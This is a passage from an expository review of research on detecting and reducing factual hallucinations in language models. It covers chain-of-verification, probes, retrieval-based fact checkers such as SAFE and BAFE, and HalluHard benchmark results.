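On PopQA questions about obscure subjects, 38 to 50 percent of answers fell into the confabulation group and 13 to 31 percent into the entrenched group. Errors about little-known people therefore seem to vary more often than they repeat, which is moderately good news for checking such claims. But the counts appear to include right answers too. Chauhan also notes that a model may fall back on the most common answer to a type of question, such as "politician" when asked for an obscure person's occupation. The model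 can repeat such a guess every time even though it has no information about the person.

### From short questions to long texts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. Chauhan proposes sorting the individual claims in a long answer the same way, but has not tested this. A program would have to recognise the same claim in differently worded samples and decide which tokens' probabilities represent the model's confidence in it.

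The share of repeated errors could also differ in long texts. A question makes every sample address the same point, while a biography lets the model choose which details to include. Ten biographies of Marta Ellingrud might all give a birth year, but only one might mention a speech. Results from short questions are therefore most likely to apply to details that almost every biography includes, such as birth years, birthplaces and professions. Optional details should vary more, unless a repeated error, such as a wrong profession, leads to them.

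The filtering experiment by Bouchard and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on the share of false claims that are repeated errors. After the less consistent half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies was removed, less than a fifth of the false claims remained. A false claim that recurred in nearly every sample would probably have been among them, so repeated errors made up at most about a fifth of the false claims in those biographies, a smaller share than in most of the short-question tests. This result is for only one model, and some of the remaining claims counted as false may have been true but not mentioned in Wikipedia.

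### Reading the answer with a second model

Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors are often specific to one model. They gave five other models the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B made a repeated error, and each made the same repeated error in only 5 to 29 percent of cases. The overlap was greatest with Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family.

Their cross-model probe uses this difference. A second model reads the answer, and a separate probe looks for signs of error in that model's hidden states. If s₁ is the error score from the model that wrote the answer and s₂ the score from the second model, the combined score is

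(1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

where λ sets the weight of the second model. A value of 0.5 worked well with every second model they tried.

The second model raised the average AUROC for repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83 on a new set of questions, and from 0.81 to 0.86 on the set the probes were trained on. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on trivia questions, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.95, while one with 3 billion raised it only to 0.88. Much of the benefit may come from the larger model's broader factual knowledge.

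A simpler method, which needs no access to hidden states, is to ask another model whether the answer is right. In Chauhan's tests, GPT-4o judged Llama 3 8B's answers to PopQA questions with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the best agreement check. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, the best judge reached 0.74 and the best agreement check 0.77. These figures cover all errors, not just repeated ones, but they suggest that a second model helps most when it is stronger than the first.

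### Looking inside the model

Even when a model gives one token a probability of 95 percent or more, the rest of the probability can be concentrated on a few other tokens or scattered across many. Huang and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the model's final probabilities. Entropy separated confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, clearly better than agreement did. But discarding the most doubtful fifth of Mistral's confident answers raised accuracy only from 74.6 to 77.7 percent. Probes on hidden states did somewhat better in a separate test, with AUROCs of about 0.8.

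Probes also have trouble with unanswerable questions. Chauhan trained a probe on trivia questions, using the final layer of Llama 3 8B, and it scored 0.43 on the unanswerable set. A probe on an earlier layer scored 0.63, so the model's hidden states contained a weak sign of the problem that was missing from its output.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, test how fragile an answer is. Their method computes a gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make the answer more likely. It then adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes the gradient again. If g is the original gradient and g′ the one with noise, the error score is

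S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

The score is high if the gradient is large and its direction changes easily. The idea is that a model learns a well-established fact from many different texts, which makes its knowledge of that fact robust, while a memorised mistake has less support.

The researchers tested this on questions to which a model gave highly consistent answers in five samples. The method had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. It beat the best alternative in each test by about 0.12 on one set of questions but by less than 0.03 on the other two. The method needs a named entity in the answer, so it may not work for a false birth year. Rare true facts can also look as fragile as memorised mistakes, as Liew and colleagues acknowledge, and this is a more serious problem for biographies.

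The remedies require very different levels of access. Their results come from different models and questions, so the table does not rank them:

| Remedy | AUROC without it | AUROC with it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reads the answer | 0.75 (one probe) | 0.83 | Hidden states of both models, labelled examples |
| Entropy of final probabilities | 0.52–0.54 (agreement) | 0.69–0.73 | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
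| Gradient sensitivity | 0.58–0.71 (semantic entropy) | 0.70–0.78 | All the model's parameters |

People who use a commercial chatbot usually have none of this access, so their main option is to ask a model from another company.

Companies can also change how they train models. Huang and colleagues limited how strongly preference training could push a model towards one answer over another. With this limit, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes through the training data, 35 percent fewer than the 2,409 it made with standard training. But it had made 1,615 before preference training, so the limit mostly prevented new confident errors and removed few existing ones. After one pass, the two methods differed by only 2 percent.

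## Asking the model separate questions about its own draft

A model that writes a false birth year in the middle of a biography may give the right one when asked only for the year. Chain-of-verification uses this by having the model write a draft, turn its claims into questions, answer them and revise the draft to match the answers. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) introduced the method and tested it without a search engine, so every correction came from what the model had learned in training.

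### From draft to revised answer

The same model carries out all four steps:

1. It writes a draft in the usual way.
2. It reads the draft and writes a question about each fact.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the questions and answers.

For biographies, the final prompt presents the answers as coming from "another source" and instructs the model to write a new text from the facts on which the two sources agree.

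The variants differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers:

- **Joint:** the model writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in view.
- **Two-step:** a second prompt contains all the questions but not the draft.
- **Factored:** each question gets a prompt of its own, so the answers can't influence one another either.
- **Factor-and-revise:** this adds a comparison to the factored variant. For each question, a further prompt shows the model the original claim and the new answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

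Applied to Marta Ellingrud's biography, factor-and-revise might go like this:

| Claim in the draft | Question | Separate answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a polar explorer | What was her profession? | Polar explorer | Consistent |
| She was born in 1874 | When was she born? | 1868 | Inconsistent |
| She led an expedition to Spitsbergen | Where did she lead an expedition? | Spitsbergen | Consistent |
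| She won the Halvorsen Medal | Which awards did she win? | None known | Inconsistent |
| She thanked her crew in her speech | Whom did she thank when she received the Halvorsen Medal? | Her crew | Consistent |

The check catches the birth year even though the second answer is also wrong (the encyclopedia gives 1871). It misses the speech because the question mentions the invented medal. Hiding the draft doesn't help when a question repeats the draft's mistake, because models often accept false statements in a prompt, as they did in *PHRBench*. The model might still drop the speech when it rewrites the text, since the text no longer mentions the medal.

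With this method, a draft with 5 sentences and 17 claims takes about 40 prompts: one to write the draft, one per sentence to write the questions, two per claim to answer the question and compare the answer with the draft, and at least one for the rewrite. The answers don't depend on one another, so the model can generate them in parallel.

### Why the draft stays hidden

In the joint variant, the model answers the question about Ellingrud's birth with "1874" already in its context, and the easiest continuation is to copy it. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that models tend to repeat false claims from their own earlier text when that text is in their context. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the factored variant on mathematics problems for the same reason.

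Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much a model's tendency to correct an error depends on whose error it appears to be. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended the reply without correcting it when it was in its own.

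Tsui's "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after the user's error but only 20 percent of the time after its own, its blind spot is 75 percent, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models could correct the errors but rarely started to on their own. Tsui attributes this to post-training examples, most of which contain no self-corrections.

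These were mostly planted errors in arithmetic and logic that the models had the knowledge to fix. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made naturally, and presented them as coming from an outside source. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these. That result is a better guide to how well models catch fabrications, and it suggests that disguising the source of a claim does little by itself to help them find errors. Asking an open question goes further, because it leaves the claim out altogether.

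### Results on Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023 without chat training. It wrote biographies of the people in the FActScore set, and an automatic checker scored them. Multiplying factual precision by the number of claims gives approximate counts:

| Method | Factual precision | Claims per biography | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
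| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise removed about half the false claims, while the number of true claims fell by an average of only half a claim per biography. The second figure is net, because the rewrite can also add true claims by correcting errors, such as a wrong birth year.

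The explicit comparison contributed more to this than hiding the draft did. The factored variant left 0.8 fewer false claims than the joint one, but also 0.3 fewer true ones. Adding the comparison removed another 0.7 false claims and restored 1.3 true ones. A model that has to compare a passage with a set of answers while rewriting it probably drops some true claims along with the false ones.

Shorter biographies tend to be more accurate anyway, so brevity could explain some of the gain, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2 70B Chat's long biographies to ten sentences, precision rose only from 41.3 to 42.7 percent.

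### Lists and the wording of the questions

The method also did well on 56 list questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17 percent of the names in Llama 65B's lists were right, but the model answered about 70 percent of the separate questions about those names correctly. ChatGPT similarly listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

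The gap between 17 and 70 percent doesn't reliably show how much separate questions would help with biographies. To write the list, the model has to recall names for a given city, whereas the separate question gives it a name and asks for the city, which is probably easier. In a biography, the draft and the question both start from the person, so the question has less of an advantage.

The two-step variant did best on these lists. It cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68 and raised precision from 17 to 36 percent. The average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. A loss of this size is about what one would expect if three in ten separate answers are wrong, because a wrong answer can count against a name that belonged on the list.

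Asking separate questions can also add correct material. On 418 questions that each had several short answers, the factored variant raised precision from 40 to 50 percent and recall from 38 to 46 percent.

The wording of the questions mattered when the model could not see the draft. On a harder set of 55 list questions, the factored variant reached a precision of 22 percent with open questions, 19 percent with yes-or-no questions, and 16 percent with a fixed yes-or-no template. In the joint variant, open and yes-or-no questions written by the model both gave 15 percent. With so few questions, these differences are only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that a yes-or-no question repeats the doubtful claim, and the model tends to agree with it. For example, ChatGPT gave Fumio Kishida's date of birth as July 29, 1957 when asked an open question, but then confirmed July 27 when asked a yes-or-no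 question.

### A test on Llama 3.1

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, ran factor-and-revise on two newer Meta models and got much less encouraging results. They scored the answers by F1@K and set K to the typical number of claims in an answer. For biographies, K was 43. The other three sets contain fact-seeking questions on many subjects:

| Prompts | Llama 3.1 70B, draft | Llama 3.1 70B, verified | Llama 3.1 8B, draft | Llama 3.1 8B, verified |
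|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 37.1 | 37.7 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| LongFact | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues explain that the method often shortened the answers, so recall fell although precision was high. The prompts had asked for as many specific details as possible. When GPT-4o judged the 70B model's biographies, it preferred the verified versions to the drafts only 31 percent of the time.

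For the larger model, the disagreement with the 2023 results comes mostly from how the biographies are scored. With K set at 43, Llama 65B's average biography scores about 31 as a draft and 32 after factor-and-revise, a gain as small as the one Chen and colleagues found. Removing four false claims has little effect on a score with a target of 43 true ones, but a reader who wants a short, reliable biography would see a clear improvement.

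The measure does not explain the results of the 8B model, whose scores fell on all four sets, by up to 19 points. A small model can go wrong at every step. It can write a bad question, answer a good one wrongly, misjudge the comparison or drop true claims in the rewrite.

There is little comparable evidence for the strongest current models. Many of them reason before they answer and may check their own claims in the process, but with the earlier reasoning still in context, as in the joint variant.

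### Checking each sentence before writing the next

Chain-of-verification starts only after the model has finished its draft. If one false claim leads to others, it would be better to stop the first one immediately. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, therefore check each sentence before the model writes the next:

1. The model writes a sentence and picks out the details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places.
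2. It turns each detail into a yes-or-no question, for example "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?"
3. It answers true, false or not enough information, from memory or from search results.
4. It corrects details marked false. If there is not enough information about a detail, it rewrites the whole sentence.
5. It checks the new sentence, adds the warning "not sure" if support is still missing, and moves on.

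This adds more when errors propagate more strongly. In the two-state model, if a false claim raises the risk for the next one by about 10 percentage points, as estimated for GPT-4o, stopping four false claims would prevent less than half of a further false claim on average. At about 20 points, the figure for small open models, it would prevent one. These further errors would often be claims like Ellingrud's speech, which separate questions handle badly, so preventing them could help somewhat more than preventing the same number of other errors.

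Without search, EVER raised the factual precision of GPT-3.5's biographies from 71.8 to 75.2 percent and that of Llama 2 7B's from 36.8 to 46.7 percent. The share of exactly right answers rose only from 32.6 to 34.7 percent on multi-step reasoning questions, where Kang and colleagues expected snowballing to be common.

Kang and colleagues also report that EVER beat chain-of-verification on Llama 65B, by 72.9 to 71.4 percent. This comparison is not reliable because they copied the second figure from Dhuliawala and colleagues, who had used a different automatic checker. The choice of checker can change a score by far more than 1.5 points. For example, InstructGPT's biographies scored 41.1 percent in one paper and 52.8 percent in the other. A fair test would ask the same model the same questions, after every sentence in one run and only at the end in the other.

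Letting GPT-3.5 use search results during the check raised its score to 94.5 percent, so better evidence helped far more than early checking did. EVER's yes-or-no questions may also have lowered the score of the version without search, because they can lead the model to agree with what it has just written. That version was also slow, taking more than three minutes per biography.

### Training models to check themselves

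A model could also learn to check itself without a long series of prompts. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to do this on trivia questions. They call the method VeriFY. Each training example records a complete check:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model writes a related question, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
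3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It then answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise it ends with a refusal.

Some of these recorded answers are false, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. VeriFY leaves them out of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

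L = −Σⱼ (1 − Hⱼ) Σₜ ln p(t | all earlier text)

Here j runs over the stages of the example and t over the tokens in stage j. Hⱼ is 1 if stage j contains a false answer and 0 otherwise. The false answer stays in the model's context, so the model can learn to react to it without learning to produce it.

The table shows how two of the models did on the trivia questions. The middle row is a self-consistency check in which the model declines to answer if its samples disagree:

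| Method | Gemma 2 9B, right | Gemma 2 9B, wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, right | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 79.9% | 14.8% |
| Agreement between samples | 74.0% | 11.3% | 58.4% | 2.1% |
| VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 75.0% | 10.1% |

VeriFY was only slightly better than sampling on Gemma, while on Llama it kept far more right answers but let through more wrong ones. Altinisik and colleagues note that the smaller Llama and Qwen models were often bad at judging whether their own samples agreed, so a better judge might have narrowed the gap.

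According to the paper's summary, false answers fell by 9.7 to 53.3 percent and recall fell by 0.4 to 5.7 percent. Both effects are larger in the detailed trivia results. With the form of training in the table, false answers fell by 32 to 70 percent across the eight models, and the models declined 6 to 14 percent of the questions they could have answered correctly.

After VeriFY training, the model writes the whole check in one pass, so its first answer is in its context when it answers the related question. VeriFY therefore resembles the joint variant in use, although its training examples came from separate answers. The examples also have to suit the model. Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5 percent of the questions after training on examples from a Qwen model.

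*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build long answers mainly from the reliable steps. On biographies, F1@K rose from 39.9 to 49.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 48.2 to 61.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models trained to refuse when unsure scored only 21.9 and 33.9, respectively, because they left out so much. The training labels came from checking claims against search results, so the method teaches a model where its memory has proved unreliable and doesn't require separate questions about the draft.

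There is reason to wait for independent tests of both methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five other methods of training models to be more factual. None of the methods reproduced in full, and on a common set of tests they produced almost no significant gains over the model without that training. One method rewarded any supported claim, relevant or not, and 36 percent of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant claims. Some of the reproductions were smaller than the originals, in one case using a tenth of the training steps, so they may understate what the methods can do.

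### When the separate answer is wrong too

Bouchard and colleagues found that questions about single claims detected errors poorly, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies. Factor-and-revise, which asks similar questions, seems to do better. If it had only deleted claims, it would have removed about 52 percent of the false ones and 5 percent of the true ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73.

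The comparison step probably explains part of the difference. A model given both "actor" and "comedian" can classify them as compatible, since Katherine Ryan could be both, whereas a detector that only checks whether answers differ would wrongly flag an error. Llama 65B's drafts were also 44 percent false, compared with 21 to 35 percent for the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested, so they may have contained more errors that were easy to find.

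Comparing the draft with the model's separate answers can't catch an error that appears in both. A model that has learned the wrong birth year for Ellingrud, 1874, will write it in the draft and give it again when asked. Asking a separate question is in effect taking one more sample in a different context, so it misses these errors just as comparing samples does.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a separate question could supply the right answer. For nearly all the models they tested, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong in 73 to 78 percent of cases, and more often both wrong than both right. So when a model got a fact wrong in a long answer, its short answer was right at most about a quarter to two-fifths of the time.

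The method can still catch some of the others, because two wrong answers often differ. One model, asked for a range of dates, gave "264 to 243 BCE" in its short answer and "264 to 241 AD" in its long one. The right answer is 264 to 241 BCE. Comparing the two answers would flag the claim but not correct it, since both are wrong. These were small models, and larger ones should answer more questions correctly.

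The method helps least with obscure subjects, where the draft and the separate answer may both be guesses. Overall, Llama 65B with factor-and-revise scored 71.4 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. PerplexityAI still scored higher on very rare facts.

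## Checking claims against retrieved sources

Comparing samples and asking separate questions both rely on the model's own answers, so neither can catch a false birth year that the model gives every time. A retrieval check searches for outside documents about a claim and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. The result doesn't depend on how consistently the first model repeats the claim. The check can still fail if the search finds the wrong documents or the judging model misinterprets them.

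### From a sentence to a verdict

Most retrieval checks follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "She was born in 1874" becomes "Marta Ellingrud was born in 1874".
3. It writes a search query, and a program runs the search.
4. A language model reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.

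Suppose the search finds only the encyclopedia entry on Ellingrud:

| Claim | What the entry contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Ellingrud was a polar explorer | The same | Settled: true |
| Marta Ellingrud was born in 1874 | 1871 | Settled: false |
| Marta Ellingrud led an expedition to Spitsbergen | The same | Settled: true |
| Marta Ellingrud won the Halvorsen Medal | Nothing about a medal | Open |
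| Marta Ellingrud thanked her crew in her speech on receiving the Halvorsen Medal | Nothing about a speech | Open |

The entry might not mention the medal because nobody awarded it, or because the entry is short. A full list of the medal's winners would settle the question, but no such list exists because the medal is made up. Pure inventions are hard to refute because people rarely write about things that never happened. A wrong date is easier to catch, since some document probably gives the right one.

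The second step can also carry an error forward. The model has to mention the medal to make the last claim complete, so the search query contains the earlier fabrication.

### SAFE and BAFE

*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE follows the steps above and also checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. For every relevant claim, it runs five Google searches, basing each new query on the earlier results. It reads only snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link.

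Zhao and colleagues found SAFE too slow for their experiments on answer length, so they built a two-level checker called BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation). At the first level, a model compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and accepts the claims that the page supports. At the second level, a model rewrites each remaining claim to stand alone and runs a single Google search, and a judge reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. BAFE counts a claim as an error if neither level supports it. It has no relevance test, because the researchers saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers and earlier work had found that the test throws out relevant claims.

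To compare the checkers, three students labelled 786 claims from 18 biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They could use any website, and the majority decided:

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

At these rates, SAFE would take about 88 hours and $90 to check one biography for each of the 183 people in the FActScore set, while BAFE would take about 22 hours and $12. Running steps in parallel would shorten both times.

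The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because a checker that approved every claim would have agreed with people more often than FActScore did. All three students agreed on 685 claims, and their Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77. These numbers imply that about 76 percent of the labels were "supported", so such a checker would have agreed with people about 76 percent of the time without catching any errors. FActScore disagreed with the majority of students on 236 claims, but only about 190 were unsupported, so it must have rejected dozens of supported ones.

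BAFE agrees with human labels at close to the rate that people agree with one another. Two students picked at random would have given a claim the same label about 91 percent of the time. BAFE's lead over SAFE is less certain, because it amounts to 38 claims from only 18 biographies and BAFE's own developers ran the test.

### Why checkers get claims wrong

FActScore's most common problem is that the page it checks claims against doesn't include the relevant fact. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but FActScore marked the claim as unsupported because the fact appears on Wikipedia's page about the film and not on the page about Flaherty.

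FActScore also handles unclear references poorly because it does not rewrite the claims. A judge given only the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" cannot determine which film it refers to.

Snippets cause a different kind of error. SAFE rejected one biography's claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, but the snippets SAFE retrieved described him only as an actor, comedian and theatre director. Some snippets also ended with notes such as "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the search words. BAFE deletes these notes before passing the results to the judge.

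More searching can lead to a worse verdict. Another claim was that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, which is correct. SAFE's searches kept returning the same line from a film database, which listed 50 nominations for awards of all kinds next to the words "Academy Awards". SAFE counted all 50 as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim. BAFE's one search also returned the Wikipedia article with the right number.

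Some disagreements have no clear answer. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 claims that the students had disagreed on and attributed only 24 percent of the disagreements to mistakes. One claim was that the pharaoh Ramesses III established Egypt's stability. Some students accepted it because he had defended the country against outside attack, while others thought defence was not the same as stability.

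### When "unsupported" means "false"

When BAFE finds no evidence for a claim, it gives the claim the same label as one that a source contradicts. Ellingrud's birth year and her medal would both count as errors, and so would a true detail about her that appears only in a 1902 local newspaper.

How much this matters depends on how many claims are false in the first place. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 10 percent of true claims and misses 10 percent of false ones. In texts with 1,000 claims, it would produce these flags:

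| False claims in the text | Flagged and false | Flagged but true | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A checker that worked well on ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 could therefore flag mostly true claims in a current model's biographies, even if the checker had not changed.

The same arithmetic affects published error rates. If e is the true share of false claims, m the share of false claims that the checker misses and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, the measured error rate is

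e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

With e at 1 percent and both m and f at 10 percent, the measured rate is 10.8 percent, nearly all of it false alarms. In OpenAI's tests on the FActScore and LongFact prompts, the lowest rate for a model with web access was 0.6 percent. A rate that low is possible only if the checker wrongly flags at most about 0.6 percent of true claims. It could also mean that the checker misses many false claims, so a low rate alone doesn't establish that a text is accurate.

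### Reading the cited source

On familiar subjects, then, models with web access now make few errors that a checker can find. HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, uses much harder questions and requires the model to cite a source for every factual claim. It contains 950 opening questions:

- 250 about law, mostly from an existing set of legal questions, with some modelled on past bar exams
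- 250 about research, based on abstracts of scientific papers, half of them well known and half with only 5 to 30 citations
- 250 about medicine, based on published treatment guidelines
- 200 about coding in Python, R, Scala and Elixir

After each of the first two answers, another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 coding conversations.

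Their automatic judge checks a claim in four steps:

1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation and a statement of what the source contains.
2. A planner searches the web up to five times and stops once it has enough evidence. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF.
3. A program selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the source exists exactly as cited, and whether it fully supports the statement. If it cannot decide, a model that can browse the web takes over.

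A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. In one example, the model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would have missed this error.

Code rarely cites sources, so the judge reads the whole coding answer and looks for packages, imports, and functions that don't exist, and for calls that pass arguments a function doesn't accept. A single such error counts against the entire answer.

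### How reliable the HalluHard judge is

Two graduate students independently checked about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The table compares the judge, SAFE and an OpenAI model with web search with the labels on which the students agreed:

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the statement? |
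|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| HalluHard judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The HalluHard judge agreed with people most often about content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But it led that model on content by only about four claims. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with the judge on 94 percent of the sources and 86 percent of the content.

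Opening the source helps in some cases. One claim cited a review of leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, to support a statement about how they affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms, while the HalluHard judge found the relevant passage in the full text. Missing context like this explained half the cases in which the HalluHard judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong. In the other half, the judges differed in how strictly they read the claim.

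The judge also rejects claims that their sources only partly support. The published error rates therefore measure how often statements fail a strict citation standard, and many of the rejected statements may be true. For example, the judge rejected a reference to a physics article because the answer gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It rejected a claim about teaching methods because the cited book contained the general idea but not the sample questions in the answer.

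### What web search improved

Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, with and without web search. GPT-5.2 ran in its reasoning mode. These are the shares of claims, or of whole answers for coding, that the judge counted as hallucinations:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
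| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search made a large difference in research and medicine, where the answers depend on particular documents. It did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus 4.5 with coding. Models without search ranged from 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2 to 85.1 percent for GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. Temperature hardly mattered. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0 percent at temperature 0 and 59.6 percent at temperature 1.

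For the research questions, the results also separate false references from unsupported content. Subtracting the false references from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it does not support:

| Model | False reference | Content not supported | Real source, but unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 46% |
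| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |

The first two columns overlap because when a reference fails, the content almost always fails too. Search removed most false references from both models' answers. With Opus 4.5 it also halved the share of claims that misused a real source, but with GPT-5.2 that share hardly changed. About half the GPT-5.2 claims that cited a real paper still went beyond what the paper supports.

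Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they often had to write about a paper without reading it. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open and summarise correctly. If this explanation is right, a model that can read PDFs should do much better on the same questions.

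More reasoning sometimes lowered the rate as much as search did. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 percent with reasoning off, 28.8 percent at the low setting, 33.5 percent at medium and 25.7 percent at high. Its rate at the high setting without search was lower than the 35.6 percent at medium with search. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every setting. Both models cited more sources as they reasoned longer, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

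Models also need to recognise when they should look something up. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but little-known and others invented. Models were more likely to guess, rather than decline to answer, when the item was real. A plausible reason is that the training text mentions an obscure painting enough for it to seem familiar, but not enough for the model to learn its dimensions.

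### Results by turn

The hallucination rate rose from the first turn to the third in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and the fall to coding conversations moving toward narrower requests. A user might first ask for a whole program and later ask about one function, which leaves the model less room to invent things.

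The explanation for coding weakens the explanation for the other subjects. If the difficulty of the questions changes from turn to turn, later questions in law and medicine may also be harder. The model that played the legal user had instructions to ask specific follow-ups focused on precedents, cases or principles. A question about one aspect of a ruling requires more obscure knowledge than a general question about the law of evidence, regardless of what the answering model wrote earlier.

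The repeated references are more direct evidence, but there are not many of them. These are some of the counts for research questions:

| Model | False references | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 4% |

Across all seven models in this count, 137 of 1,860 false references (about 7 percent) came up again. A model might have invented some of these twice even without seeing its first answer. But counting only exact repeats misses new errors that grow out of an earlier one. Replacing the first answer with a checked one and asking the same follow-up questions would show how much of the rise comes from earlier mistakes.

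### Searching before and after writing

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 searched before they finished their answers, whereas SAFE, BAFE and the HalluHard judge search after the text is written. The order matters for errors already in the text.

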